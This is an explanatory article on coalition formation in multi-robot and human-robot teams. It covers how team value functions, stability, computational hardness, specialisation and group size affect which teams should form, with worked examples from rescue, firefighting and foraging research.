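# Coalition Formation in Robot and Human–Robot Teams: Choosing Group Size and Composition

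## What coalition formation is

Coalition formation is the process by which robots, people or computer programs divide into groups that act together. Economists and game theorists studied it first. Roboticists took it up when they began building teams of machines with different abilities, because such teams require decisions about which machines work together and how many go to each job.

Suppose an earthquake has brought down three buildings in one town, and the rescuers are four drones, three ground vehicles and two medics. A drone can find a survivor under a broken roof but cannot carry anyone out. A ground vehicle can pull a survivor clear, but may spend an hour looking for one if no drone is overhead. A medic can treat survivors once they are out, but only at one building at a time. If all nine rescuers go to the worst building, nobody searches the other two. If they split three ways,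 one building has no medic. Each trip across town also takes time.

Researchers run small versions of this in the laboratory. *Resource-Aware Adaptation of Heterogeneous Strategies for Coalition Formation* (2021) includes an emergency-response test on the Robotarium, a publicly accessible robot testbed, with five ground robots, four aerial robots, three miniature ground robots and one miniature aerial robot. Two to five robots had to move a 50-pound piece of debris, and two to five had to search an urban area for survivors. A third task, fetching objects from a narrow passage, required small robots.

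### The basic terms

An agent is a robot, person, organisation or program that can act and, in some models, choose its own group. Agents with the same capabilities belong to the same type, so the rescue has three types: drones, ground vehicles and medics. A coalition is a set of agents that act together. When the members are robots or people, most authors call it a "team". A coalition's composition is the number of members of each type. With drones listed first and ground vehicles second, [2, 1] means two drones and one vehicle.

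A partition divides all the agents into coalitions so that each agent is in exactly one. Some coalitions may have a single member. Computer scientists often call a partition a "coalition structure".

The value function measures how much each possible coalition achieves. For a robot working alone, it can be as simple as the expected quality of the work minus the expected cost, as in Gerkey and Matarić's (2004) *A formal analysis and taxonomy of task allocation in multi-robot systems*. A robot that does a job with quality 20 at cost 10 is then as good a choice as one that does it with quality 15 at cost 5. Groups are harder to value because a group's value is generally not the sum of its members' separate values. If a task needs a particular device, a group without that device has no value for the task, however good its members are at other things.

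Martin, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Task Allocation for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems Through Iterative Clustering*, give a search-and-rescue example. A drone alone has a benefit of 0 because it cannot complete the rescue. A drone with a ground vehicle has a benefit of 100, and adding a second drone raises this to 120 because the team finds the victim faster. From the benefit they subtract the cost of getting the team together, which in their simulations is the total distance its members travel. Teams with the same number of robots of each type have the same benefit, but their costs can differ because identical robots may start from different places.

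All of this assumes that a coalition's value does not depend on what agents outside it do. Sandholm, Larson and colleagues (1999), in *Coalition structure generation with worst case guarantees*, point out that outsiders' actions can lower or raise that value. For example, two rescue teams that need the same narrow road get in each other's way, while a team that clears the road for itself also helps the next one through. Sandholm and colleagues still think many real problems fit the simpler model, and most work on robot teams uses it.

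### Two questions

The drone-and-vehicle numbers are enough to show that "which teams should form?" is really two questions. Suppose there is one collapsed building. A ground vehicle and one drone are each 10 units of distance away, and a second drone is 15 away. Count any robot without a partner of the other type as worth nothing. Then:

- the vehicle and the near drone are worth 100 − 20 = 80;
- the vehicle and the far drone are worth 100 − 25 = 75;
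- all three together are worth 120 − 35 = 85.

If one fire service owns all three machines, it should send all three, because the far drone adds 20 to the benefit and 15 to the cost. If that drone were 25 away, it should stay at home. The designer's problem is to find the partition with the greatest total value.

Now suppose the fire service owns only the vehicle, the police own the near drone, a volunteer club owns the far drone, and whoever takes part shares the value equally. If all three take part, each gets about 28. The fire service and the police would get 40 each without the club, so they will leave it out, even though the total falls from 85 to 80. A partition is stable if self-interested agents will not leave it. Definitions of stability differ mainly in whether agents may move alone or in groups and whether a coalition may refuse a newcomer.

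An unequal split can keep the three together, such as 74 for the fire service, 8 for the police and 3 for the club. The fire service and the police together get 82, more than the 80 they could make as a pair, and the fire service and the club get 77, more than their 75. The fire service gets the largest share because it has the only vehicle and there are two drones, so it can bargain with one drone's owner by threatening to work with the other. Dividing the proceeds is one of three activities that Sandholm and colleagues include in coalition formation, along with dividing the agents into coalitions and solving each coalition's joint problem. They note that these activities interact, since which coalition an agent wants to join depends on the share it would get there.

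The right question to ask about a partition depends mostly on who owns the agents. The robots in one company's warehouse have no interests of their own and go where the company sends them, so the designer can simply look for the partition with the highest total value. When the agents have different owners, or are people who are free to quit, a partition with a high total is not much use if half its members leave. Rescue agencies working at the same disaster are in this position, as are firms that bid for a contract together. Airiau's *Lecture notes on Coalitional Games*, written for a 2009 summer school, divides the research the same way, into cooperative agents looking for the best partition and self-interested agents negotiating.

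The distinction is not entirely sharp. An owner may program robots with artificial preferences and let them pick their own teams to avoid needing a central computer. Stability is then useful for the more modest reason that the robots stop switching teams and do their work.

### Why the problem is hard

Three agents can form seven coalitions (three singles, three pairs and the trio) and five partitions (everyone alone, one of the three pairs with the third agent alone, or everyone together). A fourth agent can join any existing coalition in a partition or start its own. That gives two choices when the three original agents are together, three in each of the three partitions with a pair, and four when everyone is alone, for a total of 2 + 9 + 4 = 15 partitions.

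The number then grows very quickly. The partition counts below come from *Set Partitions*, a reference table from the US standards institute NIST, except those for 20 and 25 agents, which come from *Bell or exponential numbers* in OEIS, an online encyclopedia of number sequences. The last column is calculated for a computer that checks a billion partitions a second.

| Agents | Possible coalitions | Possible partitions | Time to check every partition |
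|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 5 | 5 nanoseconds |
| 10 | 1,023 | 115,975 | 0.1 milliseconds |
| 15 | 32,767 | 1,382,958,545 | 1.4 seconds |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | 51,724,158,235,372 | 14 hours |
| 25 | 33,554,431 | 4,638,590,332,229,999,353 | 147 years |

In 1999 Sandholm and colleagues put the practical limit for checking every way to divide agents into coalitions at about 15 agents. A much faster computer raises that limit only to about 20. Better methods exist, but Gerkey and Matarić showed that choosing robot coalitions can be written as the set partitioning problem, which is NP-hard. No known method solves every case of such a problem in time polynomial in its size.

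Grouping rescuers into interchangeable types can greatly reduce the number of assignments to consider. In the earthquake example, each of the nine rescuers can go to one of three buildings or stay put, which gives 4^9 = 262,144 assignments. If all the drones start from one depot and are interchangeable, as are the vehicles and the medics, only the number of each type sent to each building matters, which leaves 7,000 assignments. Most of that reduction is lost if the drones start from different places around town.

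This search would be unnecessary if the value function were always superadditive, meaning that any two coalitions are worth at least as much merged as apart. The best partition would then be a single coalition of everyone. An old argument holds that almost every situation is superadditive, because a merged group can always carry on doing what its parts did before. Sandholm and colleagues reply that members of a merged group have to communicate, that planning for a larger group takes more computation, and that there may not be time for either. For robots, merging can also require travel. The far drone that was worth sending from 15 units away, but not from 25, shows how a value function can favour merging in some cases and not in others.

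### The setting most robot papers assume

Gerkey and Matarić classified the problems of assigning robots to tasks by three distinctions, and roboticists still use their labels. A robot may be able to do only one task at a time (ST, for single-task) or several at once (MT). Each task may need exactly one robot (SR), or some may need several (MR). The assignment may be instantaneous (IA), based on present information with no planning for later, or time-extended (TA), with a schedule for future tasks.

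In Gerkey and Matarić's taxonomy, coalition formation is ST-MR-IA: each robot does one task at a time, tasks may need several robots, and robots are assigned without planning for future tasks. The one-task limit suits most mobile robots, because a machine that affects the world mainly by driving somewhere can only be in one place. Leaving out future planning is a more serious limitation. In their example of the time-extended problem, a depot has packages of known sizes to deliver to known addresses, and larger packages take more robots to carry. The planner has to build a delivery schedule and also make sure that a team of the right size is free for each package, which is much harder than choosing teams once.

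*A Coalition Formation Algorithm for Multi-Robot Task Allocation in Large-Scale Natural Disasters* (2017) uses instantaneous assignment (ST-MR-IA). So do Martin and colleagues, who also assume that every benefit, capability and location is known exactly. Disaster work would seem to need a schedule instead, since sending both medics to the first building may look like a mistake ten minutes later. *Learning Policies for Dynamic Coalition Formation in Multi-Robot Task Allocation* (Bezerra, 2024) drops instantaneous assignment, and its robots tell their neighbours what they intend to do and revise their assignments as they go.

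Some versions of the problem also fix the size of each team in advance. The survey *Task Allocation using a Team of Robots* (2022) describes one in which each task requires a given number of robots, and the planner only has to meet those numbers at the least cost. Martin and colleagues object that the right size is often unclear beforehand. It may help to assign more robots to each task when there are many robots and few tasks, and to shrink the teams or drop the less important tasks when robots are scarce. Any work that treats group size as a choice has to start from their version, which leaves team size open.

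### From economics to robots

Game theorists have studied coalitions since John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's 1944 book, at first focusing mostly on how a group divides what it wins. In *Hedonic Coalitions*, Greenberg and Dreze (1980) modeled people who care about which group they are in as well as what they consume. They treated optimality and stability separately, and found that reaching an outcome in which nobody can gain without someone else losing may require transfers between coalitions. Later economists dropped consumption from the definition, so in a hedonic game each agent now cares only about which coalition it belongs to. The model fits a medic who would rather work with a familiar crew than with a better-equipped one.

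Computer scientists took up coalition formation in the 1990s, when it began to seem that programs would soon negotiate on behalf of firms and people. *Coalition formation among autonomous agents* (Shehory and Kraus, 1995), first presented at a 1993 workshop, covers self-interested agents, which form a coalition only if every member gains by joining. Their *Methods for task allocation via agent coalition formation* (1998) deals with tasks that one agent cannot do, or does less efficiently than a group. It became a standard starting point for later work and won a 2014 influential-paper award from the main international body for research on multi-agent systems (Bar-Ilan University, *IFAAMAS Influential Paper Award, 2014*, 2014).

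Many coalition algorithms had been written for software agents, but Vig (2006), in *Multi-Robot Coalition Formation*, knew of no published one that had been demonstrated on a real team of robots. Vig modified a well-known algorithm and ran it on real robots. In their joint work at Vanderbilt University, Vig and Julie Adams explain that the algorithm needed modifying because robots, unlike software agents, cannot hand their resources to each other. A software agent that is short of computing time or money can receive some from another member of its coalition, so it is enough to add up what the members have and compare the total with what the task needs.

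Robots cannot lend each other hardware such as cameras and arms, so the value function has to account for which robot carries what. Suppose a task needs a camera and a gripper, and one robot in a team of two has the camera while the other has the gripper. The team has both parts, but if the gripper has to close on something small, the camera may need to be on the same robot. For other tasks the arrangement does not matter, and for some the two must be on different robots, as when one watches from above while another pushes. Robots can share what their sensors record, provided they stay in radio contact and the one with the camera keeps the right thing in view.

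Vig handled this with a market called RACHNA, in which tasks compete for robots and supply and demand set a price on each sensor. Pricing sensors made the problem smaller because many robots carry the same kinds, and in simulation the market outperformed simple task-allocation methods.

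## What a mix of capabilities is worth

Vig's market priced sensors one by one, but those prices don't determine what a whole team is worth. Roboticists usually start by describing each robot with a capability vector, a list of numbers such as its speed in metres per second, litres of water, and the square metres its sensors cover, with a zero for anything it cannot do. The value function combines the members' vectors into one number, and how it combines them determines whether a mixed team is worth more than a uniform one.

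### Sums, thresholds, products and tables

The simplest way to value a team is to total each capability across its members and take a weighted sum of the totals. For example, two fire robots that carry 50 and 30 litres have a total capacity of 80 litres. *Q-ITAGS* (Neville, Liu and colleagues, 2024) valued teams this way in a simulated emergency-response test. Under this method, a robot adds the same value whoever its teammates are, so a mixed team is worth no more than the sum of its members' separate values.

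Some capabilities cannot be summed across a team. *Robust Task Scheduling for Heterogeneous Robot Teams under Capability Uncertainty* (Fu, Smith and colleagues, 2021) takes the minimum over the members for abilities such as flying, because a team can travel by air only if all of its members can. Whether speeds add depends on the task. Two robots searching separately at 1 metre per second cover as much ground as one searching at 2, but a convoy of the two still moves at 1. *Concurrent Constrained Optimization of Unknown Rewards for Multi-Robot Task Allocation* (Singh, Srikanthan and colleagues, 2023) adds up speeds, along with payloads and sensing ranges, which suits the search but not the convoy.

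Many planners set a threshold for each capability instead, and a team succeeds if its totals reach all of them. Neville and colleagues object that this gives no credit for anything above the minimum and treats a near miss as complete failure. If a fire needs 100 litres, a team with 99 is worth nothing and a team with 300 is worth no more than a team with 100. They score quality continuously from 0 to 1. On 50 simulated problems, their planner found better-scoring assignments than a threshold-based predecessor without taking longer to finish the mission. This is unsurprising because the predecessor minimises mission time and stops at the minimum requirements.

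Multiplying capabilities makes each one depend on the others. Karam, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Altruistic Collaboration in Heterogeneous Multi-Team Systems*, model fires that water-carrying robots put out with the help of sensing robots:

fire left after one step = fire before × exp(−P × ψ × Δt / η)

P is the total capacity of the water robots, ψ measures how well the sensing robots cover the area, Δt is the length of the step, and η is a constant that sets how quickly the fire dies down. ψ is 0 with no sensing robots and between 0.5 and 1 with at least one.

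Suppose Δt/η is 0.1, three water robots have a capacity of 2 each, and ψ is 0.6. The exponent is −0.36, and the team puts out 30% of the fire in one step. If the team lacks either sensing robots or water robots, it puts out none of the fire. A fourth water robot would raise the share put out from 30% to 38%. The first sensing robot matters far more than any later one, because once ψ is above zero, better coverage can never double it.

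Karam and colleagues also ran five paired trials with 15 physical robots. Teams that could exchange robots reduced the fire to the stopping threshold in all five trials, and teams with fixed membership did so in two. The fire was simulated, so the trials test the exchange of robots and not the formula.

The most flexible option is a free table, in which the designer enters a benefit for every composition. The drone-and-vehicle benefits from Martin and colleagues form such a table. The last row below lists them, with a lone vehicle counted as 0, and the other rows show what the simpler rules give when each is set so that the pair is worth 100.

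| Rule | One drone | One vehicle | One of each | Two drones, one vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum: 50 for each robot | 50 | 50 | 100 | 150 |
| Threshold: 100 if the team has at least one of each | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Product: 100 × drones × vehicles | 0 | 0 | 100 | 200 |
| Free table | 0 | 0 | 100 | 120 |

No sum can fit the free table, because in a sum, if a lone drone adds nothing, a second drone must add nothing too. A product fits if extra drones count for less than the first, with a factor of 1 for one drone and 1.2 for two.

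The drawback of a free table is its size. For each task, it has 20 entries with two robot types and teams of up to five robots, and 3,002 with five types and teams of up to ten. Fu and colleagues chose capability vectors and requirements partly to avoid listing these values.

The form of the value function also affects which planning methods work. Many methods send each robot where it adds the most value by itself. Martin and colleagues point out that these methods do poorly on a task that needs three robots at once, because the first two robots assigned add no value. This problem can arise with any of the forms except sums.

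Thresholds, products and free tables can all express complementarity, a joint result greater than the sum of what the members achieve separately. The survey *Collaboration in Multi-Robot Systems* (Karam, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter definition, in which robots have complementary capabilities only if together they can do something that none of them could do alone. Identical robots can meet this definition, as when three of them move a package that is too big for two. Doing the same job faster does not count, so the second drone would not be complementary if it only speeds up the search, but a planner still needs to know that it is worth 20.

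### Different mixes for the same task

Several mixes can often do one job equally well. *Resource-Aware Adaptation of Heterogeneous Strategies for Coalition Formation* gives the example of a search, for which a planner could send a slow team with a large combined sensing area or a fast team with a small one. If the area searched each second is a team's speed times the width its sensors sweep, a team moving at 2 metres per second with a 30-metre sweep covers 60 square metres a second, and so does a team moving at 6 metres per second with a 10-metre sweep. The better choice depends on the other tasks, because if the slow team takes every ground vehicle, none is left to clear debris.

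Setting a single minimum for each capability works badly here. Minimums of 2 metres per second and 10 metres would admit a team that covers only 20 square metres a second, while minimums of 6 metres per second and 30 metres would reject both of the good teams. Fu and colleagues let requirements include "or" as well as "and", so either combination can satisfy a task.

Averaging is also risky when a program learns requirements from experts. If one expert sends the slow team and another the fast one, the average requirement is 4 metres per second with a 20-metre sweep, which neither team meets. For another task, if two drones can lift a load and two ground vehicles can push it, the average is one of each, which may be unable to move the load.

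Srikanthan and Ravichandar, who gave the search example, avoid this by grouping similar expert choices into separate strategies. Their program picks the strategy that best suits the available robots. In simulations with four robot types and three tasks, it recovered three strategies for each task and matched the requirements more closely than four other methods across 60 new teams. In battles in the video game StarCraft II, they found that averaging different strategies could do harm.

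### When equally able agents should specialise

The robots in all of these examples differ in what they can do. In *When Is Diversity Rewarded in Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning?*, Amir, Bettini and Prorok (2025) instead ask when a team of equally able agents does better if its members behave differently. Their theory covers differences in behaviour but not in hardware, because it assumes that swapping any two agents leaves the team's reward unchanged, which is false for a drone and a ground vehicle. They note that when abilities differ, the need for different behaviour is often obvious.

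Each of N agents has one unit of effort to divide among M tasks. The effort matrix A has a row for each agent and a column for each task, and its entry r_ij is the effort that agent i puts into task j. An inner aggregator T turns each column into a score for that task, and an outer aggregator U combines the scores into the team's reward:

R(A) = U(T(column 1), …, T(column M))

The inner aggregator is a maximum if one committed agent is enough, a minimum if the least committed agent limits the task, and a mean if only total effort matters. The outer aggregator is a minimum if the worst task determines the mission's score. Both must be symmetric and must not decrease when an agent's effort or a task's score rises.

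In a uniform team, all rows of the matrix are the same. The heterogeneity gain, ΔR = R_het − R_hom, is the best reward when rows can differ minus the best reward when they must be identical.

Suppose two identical drones must search two buildings. One drone's full effort is enough for a building, so the inner aggregator, which scores each building, is the maximum of the drones' efforts there. The mission needs both buildings searched, so the outer aggregator, which combines the scores into a reward, is the minimum. If both drones behave the same way, each gives effort c to the first building and 1 − c to the second, and the reward is at most 1/2. If each drone takes one building, the reward is 1, a gain of 1/2 over the best uniform team. With M buildings and at least M drones, a uniform team gets at most 1/M and specialists get 1, for a gain of (M − 1)/M.

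The inner aggregator is now the mean, because two half-efforts add up to as much searching as one full effort. If both drones split their effort equally between the buildings, each building scores 1/2. If each drone takes one building, each building still scores 1/2, because one drone gives it full effort and the other gives it none. The reward is 1/2 either way, so the gain is 0.

That result depends on drones being able to split their effort, and often they can't. If each drone must choose one building, a uniform team sends both to the same one, so the other building scores 0 and the reward is 0, while specialists still get 1/2. The table gives the gain for two agents and two tasks, first when agents can split their effort and then when they can't.

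| Outer aggregator | Inner minimum | Inner mean | Inner maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 0 and 0 | 0 and 1/2 | 1/2 and 1 |
| Mean | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 | 1/2 and 1/2 |
| Maximum | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |

The general tests apply to agents that can split their effort, and they depend on whether an aggregator favours uneven or even inputs. One list of numbers majorizes another if the two have the same total and, for every k, the k largest entries of the first add up to at least as much as the k largest of the second. For example, (1, 0) majorizes (1/2, 1/2). A function is Schur-convex if its value is never lower for the more uneven list, and Schur-concave if its value is never higher. The maximum is Schur-convex, the minimum is Schur-concave, and the mean is both. The sum of g(x) over the entries is Schur-convex if g is convex, like x², and Schur-concave if g is concave, like √x.

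Amir and colleagues prove that the gain from specialisation is zero whenever the inner aggregators, which turn agents' efforts on a task into a score, are Schur-concave. In any allocation, replacing each agent's effort on a task with the team's average for that task keeps total effort on each task the same and lowers no score. All the agents then behave identically, so a uniform team can match any specialised one.

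Specialising increases the reward when the inner aggregators are strictly Schur-convex (uneven inputs always score higher than even ones with the same total) and the reward rises with every task's score. The proof works by concentrating each task's effort in as few agents as possible, which raises the scores. The exception is when every best uniform plan already puts all the agents on a single task.

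Suppose two agents each have one unit of effort to divide between two tasks, and a task's score is the sum of the squared efforts put into it. If the reward is the sum of the two scores, two agents on the same task earn 2, and so do two specialists on different tasks, so there is no gain from specialising. If the reward is the sum of the square roots of the scores, specialists still earn 2, but a team whose agents all divide their effort the same way earns √2, about 1.41, whatever the division. The square root favours scoring on both tasks, and a uniform team can do that only if every agent splits its effort, which lowers the sum of the squares.

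Amir and colleagues have a weaker result for the outer aggregator. If the task scores always add up to the same total, a strictly Schur-convex outer aggregator makes the gain zero, because the best plan puts all effort into one task and identical agents can do that. Their theorem on positive gains does not cover an outer minimum, because the minimum can stay the same when one score rises. They therefore work out the minimum, mean and maximum cases separately.

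The theory also applies to thresholds on pooled effort. In the Colonel Blotto game, players divide troops among battlefields and win those where they outnumber the enemy. If allied commanders' troops add up, it doesn't matter which commander sends them, and commanders who all divide their armies alike do as well as specialists. Specialists do better if troops under different commanders fight less well together.

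Level-based foraging, a standard test for learning agents, also uses a threshold, but an agent must stand on an item to help collect it. Most robots are closer to these foragers than to the commanders. When one agent is enough to collect any item, a uniform team collects one item per step, while a specialised team collects as many as there are agents or items, whichever is fewer.

### Experiments with learning agents

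Amir and colleagues tested their predictions with reinforcement learning, in which agents learn from rewards by trial and error. They compared teams whose members each had a separate neural network with teams that shared one network. In a one-step game with four agents and four tasks, the theoretical gain with an inner maximum and an outer minimum or mean is 0.75 when agents can split their effort. The learned gains were 0.69 and 0.72, and those for the other combinations were close to zero. When each agent had to choose one task, the learned gains matched the theory exactly. With eight agents and eight tasks, separate networks sometimes did worse than a shared one where the theoretical gain is zero, because they took longer to learn to act alike.

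Later experiments used simulations in which agents have to travel. When two agents had to reach two goals, with an inner maximum and an outer minimum, agents with a shared network steered for the midpoint between the goals, while agents with separate networks went to one each. The gain from separate networks was 0.21. In a game of tag with two escapees, the same aggregators gave a gain of 3.47, on a different reward scale. With an outer mean the gain was 0.36, but the standard deviation across runs was 1.44, too large to confirm a gain. In a football drill, the aggregated reward was only part of the agents' total reward, and the theory still predicted which cases would show a gain.

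They also wrote an algorithm that adjusts the reward to maximise the gain. In the goal-reaching task, it moved towards a convex inner and a concave outer aggregator, the combination the theory favours, even when it started from the opposite one.

The advantage of separate networks can disappear without any change in the reward. When Amir and colleagues gave the goal-reaching agents a range sensor and gradually extended its reach, the advantage shrank to nothing. Agents that can detect each other can divide up the goals while running the same program. This is consistent with the theory, because the agents still behave differently. Even when the reward requires specialists, that alone is not a reason to write a separate program for each robot, because better sensing or communication may be enough.

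One program can also serve robots with different hardware if it has information about that hardware, though it is less reliable with unfamiliar teams. *CASH* (Fu, Jain and colleagues, 2025) trains a shared network that receives every robot's capabilities and uses them to set part of each robot's decision rule. In a simulated fire-fighting task, robots with different speeds and water capacities succeeded 96% of the time on the kinds of team used in training, and 67% on new teams with capabilities outside the training range. An ordinary shared network given the same information fell from 97% to 56%. With imitation learning, in which the network copies an expert, *CASH* fell from 100% to 92%.

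### Where the numbers come from

Martin and colleagues rely on the designer to supply the benefits, using expertise or data. Neville and colleagues and Singh and colleagues doubt that people can easily write down task requirements, because people who make good decisions are often poor at explaining how they made them.

If records of past teams exist, a program can learn a task's requirements from them. *Learning Task Requirements and Agent Capabilities for Multi-agent Task Allocation* (Fu, Smith and colleagues, 2022) does this with pairs of team compositions and results. For 40 tasks and six types of agent, learning took about 12 seconds and left prediction errors of 0.5–2%. Because the learned requirements are linear, the model cannot represent a task that either two drones or two ground vehicles can do but one of each cannot.

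Without records, the robots can try out teams. Singh and colleagues use a bandit algorithm, which balances trying uncertain options against repeating good ones. Each trial assigns teams to all the tasks at once, because the tasks run at the same time and share a limited set of robots. In simulations with six randomly generated sets of robots, the algorithm found assignments that earned 95.5% of the best possible reward on average. Choosing trials separately for each task reached 77%, random trials 68%, and a fixed grid of options 29%.

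In a simulated emergency with fires, debris and an area to map, the full method was only marginally better than choosing trials separately for each task. Each run allowed 400 trials, though both methods came within about 4% of their best result in the first 100. Running that many trials is easy in a simulator but infeasible with robots at a real fire, so the quality of the simulator matters a great deal.

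Neville and colleagues reduce the number of trials by testing whichever team their model is least certain about. On data from the American football video game Madden NFL, in which each player has 53 traits and a rating for each position, their model learned the ratings from fewer examples than it needed with random sampling. This shows that the sampling is efficient, but because each rating is a weighted sum of one player's traits, it gives little evidence about whether the method can learn how teammates complement each other.

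Both groups learn how performance depends on pooled capabilities, not on which robots took part, so what they learn about litres of water or sensing range also applies to new robots. By contrast, a score for how well robot 3 works with robot 7 is useless once robot 7 breaks down. These methods also have to learn which capabilities matter most. *Inferring Implicit Trait Preferences for Task Allocation in Heterogeneous Teams* (2023) infers these priorities, and reports that earlier capability-based methods treated all capabilities as equally important.

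### What errors cost

An error in the estimated benefit matters only if it changes which robots are sent. In the earlier example, adding the far drone to the vehicle and the near drone raised the total from 80 to 85. Suppose the second drone really adds only 10 to the benefit, not 20. The three robots are then worth 110 − 35 = 75, which is 5 less than the pair. If the far drone had been next door, sending it would still have been the right choice despite the error.

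If no estimated benefit is off by more than e, and there are m tasks, the assignment that looks best is at most 2em worse than the true best. This is because the estimates can overrate the chosen assignment by up to e per task and underrate the best one by the same amount. In the example, e is 10 and m is 1, so the loss could not exceed 20.

When a model multiplies capabilities, errors in their estimates compound. In the fire model, overestimating both the water capacity and the sensing effectiveness by 10% overestimates their product by 21%. When a task has a threshold, a small error can turn success into failure. Suppose a fire needs 10 litres a second, and each robot delivers 5 on average with a standard deviation of 1. If the variations are independent and normally distributed, two robots fall short half the time, even though their average total meets the requirement. Three robots succeed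 about 99.8% of the time.

Fu and colleagues (2021) build this uncertainty into the planning. Their planner weighs travel time and energy against the average shortfall in, for example, the worst 5% of cases. They argue against penalising variation in the robots' performance, because variation is harmless when a team has far more capability than it needs. Their method handled problems with up to 140 agents and 40 tasks in tests based on a capture-the-flag game and on service robots in a pandemic. The plans stay fixed once the robots set out, so the only protection is spare capacity, and a spare robot at one fire is not available for another.

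## Group size: the best size and the size that lasts

An extra robot at a fire can also get in the way of the others there. The effect of group size is easiest to see when all the agents are identical, because a team's value then depends only on its size. The best size still depends on whether the goal is total output, as for an owner with one job to do, or output per member, as for agents that split the proceeds equally. Output per member usually peaks at a smaller size.

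### Why output per member rises and then falls

Output per member can rise as a group grows if a job needs more than one member. *Mathematical Analysis of Multi-Agent Systems* describes experiments in which robots pull long sticks out of the ground. One robot can lift a stick only halfway and must hold it until a second robot arrives to finish, so a robot working alone achieves nothing. Robots can also help each other find work. In another experiment in the paper, robots collected pucks, and a robot that found one could signal to the others to come over. Doubling the number of robots halved the collection time without signals and usually cut it by more than half with them.

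Other effects reduce output per member. The simplest is that the work runs out, as when ten robots look for the last two pucks. Robots in the same space also interfere with each other. One robot's swerve can make several others swerve, so the time they lose grows quickly with crowding.

Waiting can also hurt performance. In the stick-pulling experiments, when there were fewer robots than sticks and each robot waited indefinitely, every robot ended up holding a stick and none was left to help. These robots did best when they gave up after a while. When there were more robots than sticks, some robot was always free to help, so waiting indefinitely did no harm.

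Communication also takes time. If every member has to keep in touch with every other, five members have 10 links to maintain and ten members have 45. In experiments with real robots, Rybski, Larson and colleagues found that more complex communication did not necessarily shorten the job, though it tended to make completion times less variable (*Communication strategies in Multi-Robot Search and Retrieval*). A human supervisor can also attend to only so many robots.

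Atasoy Bingöl, Töpfer and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Scalability-Aware Allocation of Swarm Robots*, describe these losses with a formula from parallel computing, the Universal Scalability Law:

output of n robots = n / (1 + α(n − 1) + βn(n − 1))

Here α measures the slowdown from competing for something shared, such as a doorway, and β measures the slowdown from coordinating, which grows with the number of pairs of robots. If both are zero, ten robots do ten times the work of one. If only α is positive, output levels off at 1/α times that of one robot. If β is positive too, output peaks at √((1 − α)/β) robots and then falls. With α = 0.1 and β = 0.01, ten robots do the work of about 3.6, and twenty do the work of about 3.

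As long as α and β are not negative, this formula makes output per robot fall from the second robot on, so it cannot describe the stick-pullers. Hamann (2012), in *Towards Swarm Calculus*, multiplies a term for cooperation by a term for interference:

output of n robots = a × n^b × e^(−kn)

The factor n^b describes how output would grow with group size if the robots never hindered each other, e^(−kn) is the share that survives interference, and a sets the scale. Total output peaks at b/k robots. Output per robot peaks at (b − 1)/k, provided b is greater than 1. With b = 2 and k = 0.2, total output peaks at ten robots and output per robot at five.

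Hamann fitted the curve to results on foraging, group decisions, gathering and moving towards a light, and it matched them well. But a curve with adjustable height, rise and fall will fit most hump-shaped data, and Hamann leaves open how far b measures cooperation.

### Measurements of robot teams

The most detailed comparison is a simulation study by Rosenfeld, Kaminka and Kraus, *A Study of Scalability Properties in Robotic Teams*. They gave groups of 1 to 30 robots nine minutes to find 40 pucks on a field of about 5 by 5 metres and carry them to a home base in the centre. They compared eight ways for robots to deal with each other and ran 100 trials for each group size.

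Robots with no method for getting around a blocked path did best in groups of three, which collected 21 pucks. A group of ten collected fewer than nine, which is less than one robot collected alone. Robots that chose at random between backing off and pressing on when they met another robot did best in groups of ten, which collected 31 pucks.

For comparison, Rosenfeld and colleagues simulated robots that could pass through one another. Ten of these collected 36 pucks, and adding robots never lowered the total. Output per robot still fell, from about 11 pucks for a single robot to 3.6 each for ten, because there were only 40 pucks to find. In a group of ten, the robots that backed off or pressed on collected 3.1 each, so most of the fall in their output per robot came from the shortage of pucks and only a small part from interference.

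Interference explains why total output falls. Rosenfeld and colleagues measured the time each robot spent avoiding, having or recovering from collisions, and found an average correlation of −0.94 between that time and the group's output. Some correlation is inevitable, since a robot can't collect pucks while it is avoiding a collision, so removing the cause was a better test. When a puck counted as delivered as soon as a robot picked it up, robots didn't have to crowd around the home base, and total output didn't drop at any group size with any method. The same happened in a task of finding the way out of a room, once the researchers enlarged the room and widened the exit.

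The size at which a team performs best is therefore partly a design choice. Robots that tried gentle avoidance first, and used the back-off-or-press-on rule only at closer range, collected significantly more pucks than robots using either method alone. Changing the delivery points also helps. In *A Scalable and Adaptable Multiple-Place Foraging Algorithm for Ant-Inspired Robot Swarms* (2016), swarms that delivered to four nests collected up to 66% more per robot than swarms that delivered to one, and the advantage was largest with 64 robots. Output per robot tended to fall as swarms grew in both designs, although the trend for the single nest was not quite statistically significant.

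Experiments with physical robots show similar limits at smaller sizes. In *The call of duty* (Krieger and Billeter, 2000), teams of up to 12 robots collected food items to keep up a nest's energy store. Teams of three and six outperformed a single robot. The store held steady with three, six or nine robots, but steadily shrank with 12. In *Ant-like task allocation and recruitment in cooperative robots* (2000), Krieger, Billeter and Keller also found that the benefits of teamwork declined in larger groups, and thought interference was the most likely reason. Georgia Tech's *More Workers Working Might Not Get More Work Done* describes robots digging in a narrow tunnel, which worked well in groups of up to three until a fourth caused a clog that stopped the work.

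Matsumoto, Kinjo and colleagues (2026) tested groups of up to 40 robots in *Learning Coordinated Visuomotor Box-Pushing from Solo Demonstrations*. The robots, each about 14 centimetres wide, pushed 28 boxes into a hole in the middle of a walled square 3.5 metres across. They did not communicate, and some met head-on and got stuck, stole boxes from each other, or pushed other robots into the hole. A control program trained on scenes with ten robots lost throughput when 20 robots ran it. Training on scenes with 20 robots made the larger group perform better and the smaller one worse, and going to 40 brought only slight gains. These results, each averaged over only three runs, suggest that the best group size depends on the group size the robots were trained on.

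Crowding can reduce the quality of a team's decisions as well as the amount of work it does. Atasoy Bingöl and colleagues simulated up to 29 robots that explored a floor of black and white tiles and decided together which colour was more common. Voting should make larger groups more accurate. For example, if each robot is right 60% of the time and judges independently, a majority vote of three robots is right 65% of the time. When the simulated robots could pass through each other, accuracy kept rising with group size. When they had to turn aside to avoid each other, they sampled less of the floor, and accuracy peaked at roughly 10 to 15 robots. For a floor with 52% of one colour, the fitted curve rises from 53% accuracy for one robot to 76% for 13, then falls to 74% for 29. Because this drop is small, the main disadvantage of the extra robots is that they could have been used elsewhere.

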